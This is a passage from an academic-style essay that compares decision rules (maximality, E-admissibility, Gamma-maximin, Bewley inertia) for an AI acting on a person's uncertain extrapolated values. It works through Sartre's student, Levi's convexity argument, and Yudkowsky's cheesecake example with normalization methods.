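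Even with a common scale, interval dominance permits options that should be ruled out. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rules on six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.7. One gamble pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails, and another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The second gamble's expected value is 0.3 − 0.4p higher than the first's, which is a positive difference for every p up to 0.7. Maximality therefore rules out the first gamble. Interval dominance permits it because its expected value is 2.78 when p is 0.7, and no other gamble has an expected value that high for every p in the range.

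In Troffaes's example, interval dominance permits five of the six gambles, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Gamma-maximin picks a gamble that E-admissibility does not permit, one that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. This gamble plays the same role as resistance work does in the student's example.

Troffaes thinks interval dominance permits too much, but recommends it as a quick first filter. With n options, interval dominance takes 2n calculations of a lowest or highest value, while maximality takes n² − n. For a thousand options, that is 2,000 calculations compared with 999,000. The filter is safe because it never removes an option that maximality would keep.

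### How the permitted options are nested

This safety follows from the definitions. Suppose that the lowest score of a is higher than the highest score of b. Then for any u in U,

u(a) ≥ min u(a) > max u(b) ≥ u(b)

so a dominates b. Everything that interval dominance forbids, maximality forbids too. The argument holds on any scale, so a bad normalization can make the filter useless but can't make it remove a maximal option.

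If U isn't empty, every unanimously best option is E-admissible, because if every u in U ranks an option first, then at least one does. The converse fails, because Britain is E-admissible but not unanimously best.

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If a is E-admissible, some function u* in U ranks it first, so u*(b) ≤ u*(a) for every other option b. An option dominates a only if it scores strictly higher than a under every function in U, so no option dominates a. The converse fails here too, because resistance work is maximal but not E-admissible.

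That failure requires at least three options. If there are only two and a isn't E-admissible, every function ranks b strictly above a, so b dominates a and a isn't maximal either. For sets of probability functions, the two rules also agree if the person can choose any lottery over the options and the set contains its boundary and every weighted average of its members. The student's set lacks these averages because it has only two members, so this result doesn't carry over to him.

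With finitely many extrapolations, any option that Gamma-maximin chooses is also maximal. Suppose b dominates a, and let u be the function under which b scores lowest. Since a scores lower than b under u, the lowest score of a is below the lowest score of b. Gamma-maximin would therefore never choose a over b, which is why no shifting of the columns could make it choose d.

This result may not hold when the set is infinite. Schervish and colleagues change their example so that the event's probability can be anything above 0.4, up to 0.75. Then f is worth more than h under every probability function in the set, but its value can be arbitrarily close to 0.4. The two options tie under Gamma-maximin because the lower limit of each one's value is 0.4.

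Unanimous improvements don't fit in this order. Resistance work is a unanimous improvement but isn't E-admissible, and Britain is E-admissible even though it isn't a unanimous improvement. A unanimous improvement doesn't have to be maximal either. If the AI could also find the student a dull clerical job with the resistance, scoring 0.35 in both columns, the job would beat the default but lose to h.

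### The case for E-admissibility

Levi proposed E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") in the 1970s, in work that includes *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). Troffaes also credits the statistician I. J. Good, and Schervish and colleagues find a precursor in Savage's discussion of group decisions.

In the 1999 paper, Levi supports the rule with an analogy to belief. You shouldn't judge a proposition true if you have ruled it out, and he thinks you likewise shouldn't judge an option acceptable if you have ruled out every evaluation on which it is best. If the student settled his values in either of the two ways, he wouldn't take the resistance work while Britain and the village were available.

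Levi also argues that maximality ignores information. He compares two versions of a choice between gambles. In the first, G₁ pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, G₂ does the reverse, and R pays nothing. The agent treats every probability from 0 to 1 as permissible. Whatever the probability, the expected values of G₁ and G₂ add up to $10, so at least one is worth $5 or more and R is never best. In the second version, the gambles win $45 and lose $55. At even odds, each is worth −$5 and R is best.

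E-admissibility forbids R in the first version and permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because no option beats another at every probability. Levi objects that maximality depends only on which option wins each pairwise comparison, not on the sizes of the gains and losses.

This objection has less force when the set contains only two extrapolations, because E-admissibility then ignores the sizes too. Like Rinard's theory, it would forbid resistance work even if that option scored 0.99 in both of the student's columns. Levi's argument works only if the set also includes averages of the functions, as his sets of probabilities do.

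The verdict on h also depends on what else is available. If the AI can choose only between resistance work and Britain, E-admissibility permits the resistance work, which comes first for the student who puts his mother first. If it can choose only between resistance work and the village, the rule permits the resistance work again, this time because of the student who puts the war first. With all three options available, it forbids it. Economists call the condition that this breaks property gamma: an option that is acceptable in each of several menus should be acceptable when we merge them. (It has nothing to do with Gamma-maximin.)

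Levi accepts the violation. Choosing h over f commits the AI only to the claim that h is better than f on some permissible evaluation, and choosing h over g commits it only to the claim that h is better than g on some permissible evaluation. These are different evaluations, and none puts h above both. His reply is consistent, but it judges h by whether someone with settled values would choose it, and the student's values aren't settled.

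### The case for maximality

Maximality satisfies property gamma, since an option that is undominated in each of several menus remains undominated when we merge them. Levi says that the term "maximal" comes from the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice, and that the statistician Peter Walley adopted it for sets of probabilities in 1991. Levi had allowed the rule in some special cases in a 1980 book, but gave it up after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld, who co-wrote the f, g, h example.

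Sen's argument is about people who have to act before they can rank all their options. In the abstract of *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses "decisional inescapability" for the fact that a choice may be due whether or not the chooser has finished judging. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. He thinks people often mistakenly take reasoning to be incomplete until it has found an optimal option.

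Sen uses the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. Either haystack would have been better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to go to one of them. If "at least as good" means "scores at least as high on every extrapolation", then Sen's optimal options are exactly the unanimously best ones. An AI that leaves the student at d because no option is unanimously best makes the same mistake as the donkey.

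Sen's argument is less persuasive as a defence of sending the student to Britain, which maximality also permits. The donkey prefers both haystacks to starving, but Britain is better than the default under only one of the student's extrapolations. Sen's more serious example is like the donkey's. Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both, and after careful thought he can't rank the two. Both disasters happen if he does nothing, so he does no harm by choosing either rescue without a ranking. Sending the student to Britain, however, may leave him worse off than if the AI had never intervened.

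Walley justifies maximality by what you would pay to exchange one option for another. As Troffaes explains it, you prefer a to b if you would pay something to have a instead of b. With a set of probabilities, you would pay only if a is worth more than b under all of them. Maximality forbids any option you would pay to exchange for another available one. On this reading, the student wouldn't pay to exchange Britain for the village or the village for Britain, but he would pay to exchange the default for resistance work.

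### The case for Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin gives every option a single number, so it can rank any two options. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it an axiomatic foundation in 1989, and *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, explains their approach. They weakened the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a mixture of A and any third gamble C to the same mixture of B and C. They required this only when C has the same value whatever happens, and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion.

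In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin recommended choosing the option with the highest guaranteed expected utility. Levi reports that they saw it as an advantage that their rule, unlike his, satisfies the usual conditions on consistent choice between menus. Levi uses guaranteed value only to break ties. He first removes every option that isn't E-admissible, then compares the lowest scores of those that remain. For the student, this eliminates resistance work, despite its guaranteed 0.4, and leaves Britain and the village tied at 0.

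Troffaes compares Gamma-maximin to playing against an opponent who sees your choice and then picks the probabilities that hurt you most. This is a strange way to picture the student's values, because nobody is choosing between his extrapolations to frustrate the AI. Gamma-maximin also does not treat the default specially. Suppose doing nothing scored 0.9 in the first column and 0.3 in the second. Gamma-maximin would still pick h, which scores 0.4 in both, and the student who puts the war first would lose more than half of what he would have had if the AI had done nothing.

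### Staying with the default

In his 1986 discussion paper *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options and replaced it with inertia. The person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it, meaning that it has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. The paper is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't.

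The Reserve Bank paper describes inertia as a form of caution, since someone who can't tell whether a change would help has no clear reason to make it. It also explains that without inertia, a person who can't compare some options might make a series of choices that contradict each other.

Applied to extrapolations, Bewley's rule tells the AI to leave d only for a unanimous improvement. It doesn't say which improvement to take if there are several. Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, narrows the choice a little by requiring that no other option dominate the new one. In symbols, the AI may choose a instead of d only if

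u(a) > u(d) for every u in U, and no b in A dominates a

and otherwise it stays with d. The student's AI then finds him the resistance work, and would pass over the dull clerical job.

The extra requirement never prevents an AI with finitely many options from improving on the default d when some option dominates d. Among the options that dominate d, take the one with the highest score under u₁. This option is undominated, because any option that dominated it would also dominate d and score higher under u₁, which contradicts the choice. When no option dominates d, d is itself undominated, so in both cases the rule permits only maximal options.

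The rule may still permit several options. If the AI could find the student a courier job that scored 0.5 in the first column and 0.35 in the second, that option would dominate d but would neither dominate h nor be dominated by it. The Reserve Bank paper notes this gap in Bewley's theory and says it could be filled in various ways, such as by taking a midpoint.

This rule comes closest to the idea that an AI should act only if every extrapolation endorses the action. Whichever way his reflection went, the student would accept resistance work in place of the AI doing nothing. E-admissibility requires the support of only one extrapolation. Maximality doesn't require support from any extrapolation, since an option passes unless they all prefer the same alternative to it. Requiring an option that every extrapolation ranks best is too strict, because a person can endorse a plan without thinking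 it is the best one.

Requiring a strict improvement can also rule out options that no extrapolation ranks below the default. Suppose the AI could get the student's mother a doctor, and this scored exactly the same as the default under the war-first extrapolation. The rule would not allow it. A weaker rule could let the AI act if no extrapolation ranks the option below the default and at least one ranks it above. Troffaes filters gambles in a similar way, first removing any gamble that another gamble at least matches on every outcome and beats on at least one.

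Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast Bewley's "for all" rule with a "for some" rule, which counts a as at least as good as b if even one probability function supports this. The "for all" rule leaves some pairs unranked, while the "for some" rule ranks every pair but isn't always transitive. In the student's table, the "for some" rule ranks the default at least as high as Britain because of the second column, and Britain at least as high as resistance work because of the first. But it doesn't rank the default at least as high as resistance work, because the default scores lower in both columns.

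Adding an extrapolation to the set can only make the AI that waits for a unanimous improvement do less, while it can only give an AI that follows maximality or E-admissibility more freedom. Suppose that after more study, the AI adds a third extrapolation, on which the student becomes a pacifist. He would then rank the village first, the default second, resistance work third and Britain last. Resistance work no longer dominates the default, d, so the cautious AI does nothing. Maximality now permits all four options, because nothing dominates d any more.

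### What counts as doing nothing

"Every extrapolation endorses it" has no definite meaning without a specified alternative. Gerasimou distinguishes two cases with an insurance example. Someone who already has policy A and could switch to B or C can compare both with their status quo. An uninsured person considering A, B and C can put off choosing, but putting it off isn't another policy.

In Gerasimou's model, which covers the second case, a person chooses an option only if it dominates at least one other option and no option dominates it. If no option dominates any other, the person puts off the choice. Suppose the AI has no idea what will happen to the student if it does nothing, so it can't score d. It can then compare only f, g and h, and because none of them dominates another, it waits.

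Now somebody offers a second passage to Britain on a leakier boat, which scores 0.9 in the first column and −0.1 in the second. The student wouldn't choose this boat on either extrapolation. But the original passage dominates it and neither of the other options dominates it, so under the model the AI now sends him to Britain. Gerasimou built the model to describe how people choose, and counts it as a success that the model captures this "attraction effect", in which adding an inferior copy of a product makes the original more popular. In an AI the same behaviour would be a weakness, since anyone who could add useless options could steer it. If d has a score, adding the leakier boat doesn't get Britain chosen, because Britain scores 0 in the second column and the default scores 0.3.

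Naming a default doesn't make the rule neutral, though. Suppose the AI booked the passage yesterday, and the student will sail tonight unless it cancels. Doing nothing now leads to Britain, so f is the default. No other option scores higher than 1 in the first column, so nothing dominates f, and the AI lets him sail. The student's extrapolations haven't changed since before the booking, when an AI following the rule would have found him work near home.

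## A second-best compromise: whether averages of extrapolations count

Suppose the resistance now offers the student a new job, helping to run an underground newspaper a few streets from his mother's home. This job (h) scores 0.6 on both extrapolations, where the old one scored 0.4. Britain (f) still scores 1 if he puts the war first and 0 if he puts his mother first, the village (g) scores the reverse, and doing nothing (d) scores 0.3 either way.

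Whichever way his reflection went, the student would now prefer the newspaper job to a coin flip between Britain and the village, which is worth only 0.5 to him. E-admissibility still forbids the job, because no extrapolation ranks it first.

One way to avoid this is to widen the admissible set. Between a student who puts the war first and one who puts his mother first, there could be one who cares about both, and he might rank the newspaper job first. The simplest description of his values is a weighted average of the other two students' values. A set that contains every such average of its members is convex, and decision theorists disagree about whether an admissible set must be convex.

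### What averaging changes

Give the war-first function u₁ a weight w between 0 and 1, and the mother-first function u₂ the rest. The averaged function is

u_w(a) = w·u₁(a) + (1 − w)·u₂(a)

and it scores the options like this:

| Weight on u₁ | f: Britain | g: the village | h: the newspaper | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | the village |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | the village and the newspaper |
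| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | the newspaper |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Britain and the newspaper |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Britain |

The newspaper job ranks first or ties for first at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If these averages belong to the set, E-admissibility permits f, g and h, and still forbids doing nothing.

Adding averages to the set doesn't change which options dominate which. If a scores higher than b in both columns, it also scores higher on every average, because each average applies the same weights to both options. Adding functions to a set also never creates a new dominance. Maximality depends only on dominance, so it permits the same options as before. The same argument with "at least as high" shows that the unanimously best options stay the same. Gamma-maximin doesn't change either, because an average of two scores is never below the lower one.

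The rule that permits whatever comes first on *some* average gives the same answer on any scale, even though it uses averages. Multiplying the second column by 100 changes the weights at which each ranking occurs, but not which rankings occur. The newspaper job, for example, then comes first only for weights between about 0.985 and 0.993.

Measuring how widely an option is supported does require a common scale. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) measures the extent of an option's E-admissibility by the size of the set of probability functions on which it ranks first. By the same measure, the newspaper job ranks first on a fifth of the weights in the table, and Britain and the village on two fifths each. After the rescaling, the village ranks first on more than 98% of the weights, though the preferences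 in both extrapolations are unchanged.

### George, Tony and the phased withdrawal

Levi's main example of a compromise like the student's is about the Iraq War. In the 2006 paper, George and Tony differ only in their probabilities, but George wants to stay the course and Tony now wants to cut and run. Both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. If theirs are the only two permissible probability functions, E-admissibility rules out the phased withdrawal, and they have to choose between the two extremes.

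Levi sets each man's best option at 1 and his worst at 0. He calls the phased withdrawal second worst if it scores below 0.5 for both men, and second best if it scores at least 0.5 for both. He wants the rule to forbid a second-worst compromise and permit a second-best one. With only the two men's functions in the set, E-admissibility forbids both kinds and maximality permits both. When the set also includes the averages of those functions, E-admissibility permits only the second-best kind, which Levi takes as a strong reason for convexity.

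He goes further and says that, given convexity, a compromise is forbidden exactly when it is second worst. This is true when the two men give the compromise the same score, but not in general. Suppose George scores the phased withdrawal at 0.9 and Tony scores it at 0.05. It isn't second worst, since George's score is well above 0.5, but no weighted average of their scores ranks it first. At even weights it scores 0.475, against 0.5 for either extreme, and at a weight of 0.9 on George it scores 0.815, against 0.9 for staying the course.

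### The exact condition

Suppose a compromise scores x under u₁ and y under u₂, both between 0 and 1, and its rivals score (1, 0) and (0, 1). Some average ranks it first if and only if

x + y ≥ 1

If x + y is at least 1, then under even weights each rival scores 0.5 and the compromise scores (x + y)/2, which is at least 0.5.

If the sum is less than 1, let s = 1 − x − y be the shortfall. Suppose a biased coin sends the student to Britain with probability x + s/2 and to the village with probability y + s/2, which add up to 1. The toss is worth x + s/2 under u₁ and y + s/2 under u₂, so it beats the compromise under both and therefore on every average. But on any average, the toss can't be worth more than the better of Britain and the village, so at least one of them also beats the compromise.

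For the old resistance job, which scored 0.4 in both columns, the coin is fair and worth 0.5 in each. For George and Tony's withdrawal, the coin would have them stay with probability 0.925 and leave with probability 0.075, which gives George 0.925 instead of 0.9 and Tony 0.075 instead of 0.05.

A compromise falls short exactly when both extrapolations rank the same gamble between their favourite options above it. E-admissibility forbids such a compromise even if nobody intends to take the gamble.

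A compromise that passes the test may still be bad for one of the extrapolations. A job that scored 0.95 for the war-first student and 0.1 for the mother-first one would pass because the scores sum to 1.05, although the mother-first student would rather the AI did nothing. E-admissibility already permitted the Britain option, which the mother-first student likes even less. Counting the averages allows more compromises but doesn't make the rule cautious.

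### When maximality and E-admissibility coincide

The coin toss is a simple case of Walley's result that maximality and E-admissibility agree when every lottery is available and the set of probability functions is convex and closed (it contains its own boundary). Schervish and colleagues reprove this result and extend it. Under the same conditions on the probability functions, if no function in the set ranks an option first, then some lottery over options that at least one function does rank first beats it according to every function.

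We can apply the result to the student by treating each extrapolation as a state of the world and its weight as a probability. The set of all averages of a finite list of extrapolations is convex and closed, so the result holds for him whenever the AI can use lotteries. With the old resistance job at 0.4, maximality permitted h but E-admissibility didn't. Once the even toss is added, it dominates h, so maximality forbids h too. Both rules permit the newspaper job at 0.6.

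Jansen and colleagues also show that E-admissibility permits a lottery exactly when some single function in the set ranks first every option the lottery could select. With the newspaper job at 0.4, Britain and the village tie for first when the weights are equal, so any toss between them is permitted. With the newspaper job at 0.6, no average puts both of them first, so every toss between them is ruled out. A toss between Britain and the newspaper job is still permitted, because those two tie for first at a weight of 0.6.

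The match between the rules can fail if the set lacks part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues show this with three gambles on three possible states. Gamble A pays 0.2 whatever happens. Gamble B pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise. Gamble C pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. If the first two states have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected values are

A: 0.2  B: p₁  C: 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂

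The set contains every probability function for which p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, except that p₂ must be strictly less than 2p₁ when p₁ is 0.2 or less. Gamble C never comes first. When p₁ is 0.2 or less, C is worth less than 0.2 and A beats it. When p₁ is higher, C is worth at most 0.2 and B beats it.

But no lottery over A and B beats C at every point in the set. A alone ties with C when p₁ is above 0.2 and p₂ is exactly 2p₁. A lottery with any chance of B is worth less than 0.2 when p₁ is below 0.2, and C's value there can be as close to 0.2 as you like. So C is maximal but not E-admissible. If we add the missing point with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three gambles are worth 0.2 there and C becomes E-admissible. An AI that uses a finite list of extrapolations and all their averages never has such a point missing from its set.

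### Levi's case for convexity

Levi's argument for admitting the averages has two steps. The first is that the functions that keep everything George and Tony agree on, including their agreements about lotteries, are the weighted averages of their two functions. This is a version of a social choice theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a far more general version, which also covers people who can't rank every pair of options.

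This step rules out everything except the averages, but it doesn't show that the averages are admissible. To show that, Levi relies on the principle that people who suspend judgment shouldn't rule out a function without a reason. As he puts it, convexity requires "keeping an open mind", and without convexity people don't have to keep one.

The principle depends on his view that probability and utility functions are neither true nor false. If George believes that a bridge is standing and Tony believes that it has been destroyed, suspending judgment leaves them with only those two possibilities. If they disagree about probabilities or utilities instead, they are not limited to the two functions they started with, and others may be just as permissible.

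An AI that merely doesn't know which of the student's two extrapolations is right is more like the men with the bridge. It has no reason to think the truth is an average. At even odds it would still choose the newspaper job, but it would use the average only to choose an action. The AI needs Levi's principle when the student's values are indeterminate and it has to decide which functions count as acceptable readings of him.

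The principle of not excluding a reading of someone's values without a reason is riskier for an AI that follows E-admissibility than for George and Tony in conversation. Ruling out fewer functions is a form of modesty when two people are opening an inquiry, but for the AI it increases the number of permitted actions. The AI can then act on a reading of the person without a reason to favor it.

### When beliefs differ as well as values

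Averaging runs into a mathematical obstacle if the extrapolations disagree about facts too. Suppose the war-first student thinks it 80% likely that the Allies will land within a year, and the mother-first student thinks it 20% likely. Two prizes are on offer, a part in the fighting and a year with his mother, and each student values his favourite at 1 and the other prize at 0, the same as getting nothing. A prize that he receives only if the Allies land, or only if they don't, has these expected utilities:

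| Prize and condition | War first | Mother first | Even average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fighting, if the Allies land | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A year with his mother, if the Allies land | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The fighting, if they don't | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A year with his mother, if they don't | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On the average of the extrapolations, the fighting is worth four times as much as a year with his mother if the Allies land, and a quarter as much if they don't. Nobody with one set of probabilities and one set of values could have these numbers, because the probability of each case would multiply both values equally, so their ratio would be the same whether or not the Allies land. Other weights change the two ratios, but the first stays sixteen times the second unless one extrapolation gets all the weight.

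In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved the general result that when two people differ in both beliefs and values, no compromise between them keeps all their shared preferences and still has a single probability function and a single utility function. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, by the same three statisticians, shows that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions even if the student can value the fighting more when the Allies land.

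Levi accepts the theorem but replies that it concerns the wrong kind of average. His cross-product condition pairs every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function, so George and Tony would have four points of view to consider if they differed in both respects. The AI would average the beliefs and the values separately, then admit every combination. The set would include a student who thinks a landing 50% likely and values the two prizes equally, which is a coherent state of mind.

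The drawback is that agreements between the original two extrapolations lose their force when they rest on opposite beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) deliberately accept a similar loss in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They argue that a society need not endorse every unanimous preference, and state a weaker unanimity condition under which society's probabilities and values are each averages of its members'.

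Levi defends the cross product in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* by arguing that beliefs should be based on evidence, and that a conflict in someone's values is not evidence about the world. Seidenfeld and his co-authors instead derive beliefs and values together from a person's preferences between gambles, so they see no reason to separate the belief-value pairs and recombine them.

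Levi's position is easier to defend for one person's extrapolations than for two politicians. The AI can use its own estimate of the chance of a landing for both versions of the student, so the beliefs no longer differ. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the AI can average the values without contradiction.

### What the student's preferences leave open

The student's own comparisons can't tell the AI whether the averages belong in the set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, study people who can't rank every pair of lotteries. They represent such a person by a set U of utility functions, where the person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

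E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

and E_p(u) is the expected utility of p under u. They prove that a closed, convex set of this kind exists whenever the person's preferences are transitive and meet the usual conditions of independence and continuity. (They also require the space of prizes to be compact, which any finite list of prizes is.)

The theorem does not support convexity, because of the uniqueness result that goes with it. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone, which we get by adding constants to the functions, multiplying them by non-negative numbers, summing them and including the limits. The student's two columns generate the same cone with or without their averages, so both sets always agree on whether one lottery is at least as good as another.

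Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, builds a cone from a person's preferences and treats the whole cone as that person's utility. For the student, the cone is the largest set that fits his preferences, and his two columns are a much smaller set. The two sets give different answers only to a question about three options at once, such as whether the newspaper job is acceptable when Britain and the village are both available.

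### Could the student become the average?

If the admissible set is supposed to contain the values a person could reach through reflection, the AI has to find out whether he could reach an average of his extrapolations that way. The answer probably depends on the kind of value in dispute.

Levi's *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982) describes Mr. Unsurething, who prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing. He can't decide whether the gap in value between nothing and $1 million is more or less than ten times the gap between $1 million and $5 million. If one course of reflection would lead him to a ratio of 8 and another to 12, every average of the two gives a ratio in between. It would be strange if he could end up at 8 or 12 but never at 10.

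The student's case is less clear. With even weights, the averaged student would trade his mother's care against the war at a fixed rate, and would be indifferent between leaving for Britain and staying in the village. Some people do reach a balance like that. But the argument that persuades him to stay may be that nobody should weigh a mother against a cause at all, and the argument that persuades him to leave may be that private ties don't count in an occupied country. Neither argument would then support a mixture of the two conclusions, and he might never reach one, whatever order the AI chose for his reading.

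Levi's 1982 paper offers a way to choose without deciding this. He argues that a rational agent may act while a conflict of values is unresolved, and that Sartre's student needn't regard what he does as best, all things considered. If the AI finds him the newspaper job, neither he nor the AI has to claim that his true values lie halfway between the two columns.

But E-admissibility still depends on whether averages count. Levi's reason for the rule was that an option is unacceptable once you have ruled out every evaluation on which it is best. If the student could never come to value the war and his mother about equally, and the AI rules out the averages for that reason, then the newspaper job is unacceptable by Levi's standard. Maximality permits it whether or not the averages are in the set, because neither Britain, nor the village, nor any toss between them is better for him on both extrapolations.

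## The cheesecake example: scaling extrapolations and weighting them by plausibility

Suppose an AI simulates a thousand courses of reflection for the student, and 950 of them end with his mother first. Maximality and E-admissibility would permit the same options if only 50 had ended that way. To use the count, the AI could give each extrapolation a plausibility weight, based on how credible it is as a reading of his values, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal contains an example that both this method and acting only on agreement handle badly.

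### Promoting cheesecake and protecting it

The example supposes an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand now. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

We can apply this to Fred alone and put numbers on it. On one extrapolation, with a weight of 0.8, a life full of cheesecake is worth 1000 more to him than the life he would have if the AI did nothing. On the other, with a weight of 0.2, it is worth 1 less, because he would get a little tired of it. The expected gain is

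0.8 × 1000 + 0.2 × (−1) = 799.8

so an AI that maximizes the weighted total fills Fred's life with cheesecake. An AI that waits for a unanimous improvement leaves him alone, because the second extrapolation is slightly against it.

Suppose developers are about to gut the last bakery in town that makes cheesecake, and the AI could stop them. Stopping them is again worth 1000 to Fred on the first extrapolation, but −1 on the second, since he would have liked the gym they plan to build there. The numbers are the same as before, so both AIs treat the bakery as they treated the cheesecake diet.

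| | Fill Fred's life with cheesecake | Save the bakery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Yudkowsky wants | probably not | probably yes |
| Weighted total | yes | yes |
| Unanimous improvement | no | no |

The unanimity rule has a bias towards caution, but only about the AI's own actions. If the AI were considering gutting the bakery, the first extrapolation would be enough to stop it. But Yudkowsky also wants the AI to stop other people from doing things Fred would predictably regret, which requires the AI to act.

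The weaker version of the rule, which requires one extrapolation in favour and none against, would save the bakery if Fred had no interest in the gym. But it would also bring him cheesecakes whenever the second extrapolation was indifferent to them. It distinguishes actions by whether any extrapolation opposes them, not by whether they prevent or promote something.

Yudkowsky says that distance and spread should weaken the force of "do this" much faster than the force of "don't do that". One way to read this is as a discount on the gains from promoting something. Even with a 99.9% discount, the total here would still be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and Fred would still get his cheesecake.

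Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI needs more agreement to steer people into a narrow range of futures than to rule one out, and this idea works better. A life full of cheesecake and a town with no cheesecake are both narrow ranges. If the AI needed 95% of the weight to bring about the life full of cheesecake, but only 50% to prevent the town without it, then 80% would give Yudkowsky's answer in both cases. These thresholds apply to how much weight favours an action and don't use the 1000 or the −1.

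### Where the 1000 comes from

The weighted total has the opposite problem, because the 80% hardly affects the decision. With stakes this lopsided, the AI would promote cheesecake at any probability above 1 in 1001. The result depends on how the 1000 compares with the 1, and those numbers come from two different utility functions, each with an arbitrary unit. Multiplying the second function by 10,000 changes nothing about what Fred wants, but the total becomes 0.8 × 1000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1200, and the AI leaves him alone.

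In general, a weighted total favours an action a over the default d when

w₁·(u₁(a) − u₁(d)) + w₂·(u₂(a) − u₂(d)) > 0

Multiplying u₁ by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying w₁ by it. So an AI that knew the plausibility weights exactly but had no common scale could turn 80 to 20 into any other ratio by rescaling u₁. If it acted only when every choice of scale gave the same answer, it would act only when the extrapolations agreed, and the weights would make no difference.

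Within one extrapolation, "huge" means that Fred would give up a lot of other things for cheesecake. To compare two extrapolations, the AI could find something he values in both, such as a year of healthy life, and scale them so that it's worth the same in each.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show what can go wrong with a shared yardstick of this kind. They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and weights each theory by how much she believes it, which raises the same problem of scale. Suppose she is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that values saving lives equally but forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. One millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ is still 10⁹⁴, so on this weighting she should refuse to tell a lie that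 would save billions of people.

The result also depends on how she scales the theories against each other. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by wellbeing per person. If she scales them to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines nearly every practical decision, because real decisions involve billions of people. If she scales them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines nearly every one. Either result can occur even if she believes the other theory much more strongly.

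### Range and variance

Normalization doesn't need a yardstick. It rescales the utility functions so that some statistic of their scores is the same for all of them. The simplest choice is the range, which means giving each function's best option 1 and its worst 0, as in the student's tables. Another is the variance, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean.

Extrapolations of a person's values can disagree. Suppose Fred's values have two equally plausible extrapolations. On the first, he cares about cheesecake and almost nothing else. On the second, he cares only about spending time with other people. The AI can get him a lifetime's supply of cheesecake, a place in a baking class that spends one evening on cheesecake, or a place in a choir, or it can do nothing.

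| Option | u₁: cheesecake | u₂: company | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheesecake supply | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 |
| Baking class | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Choir | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns already run from 0 to 1, so to give them equal ranges we just add them, and the baking class wins because of its one evening of cheesecake. To give them equal variances, we divide each column by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), which is about 0.43 for the first column and 0.5 for the second. The first is smaller because three of that column's four scores are at or near 0. Dividing by it stretches the first column more, and the cheesecake supply wins.

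Scaling by variance also gives an odd result. If the choir closes, the standard deviations become about 0.46 and 0.47, and the totals are 2.17 for the cheesecake and 2.23 for the baking class. The AI would therefore buy Fred cheesecake if he could join a choir and sign him up for baking if he couldn't, even though it wouldn't choose the choir when it was available.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a normalization *narrow* if, like this one, it uses only the options at hand. They show that every narrow method can produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A when it compares each pair separately. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to every theory. They prefer a *broad* method, which calculates the statistic over all the sets of options the person might ever face, weighted by how likely she thought each set was before learning anything. They admit that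 this would be much harder to use. For Fred, the AI would need odds on every choice he might face, and he may face quite different choices on the second extrapolation.

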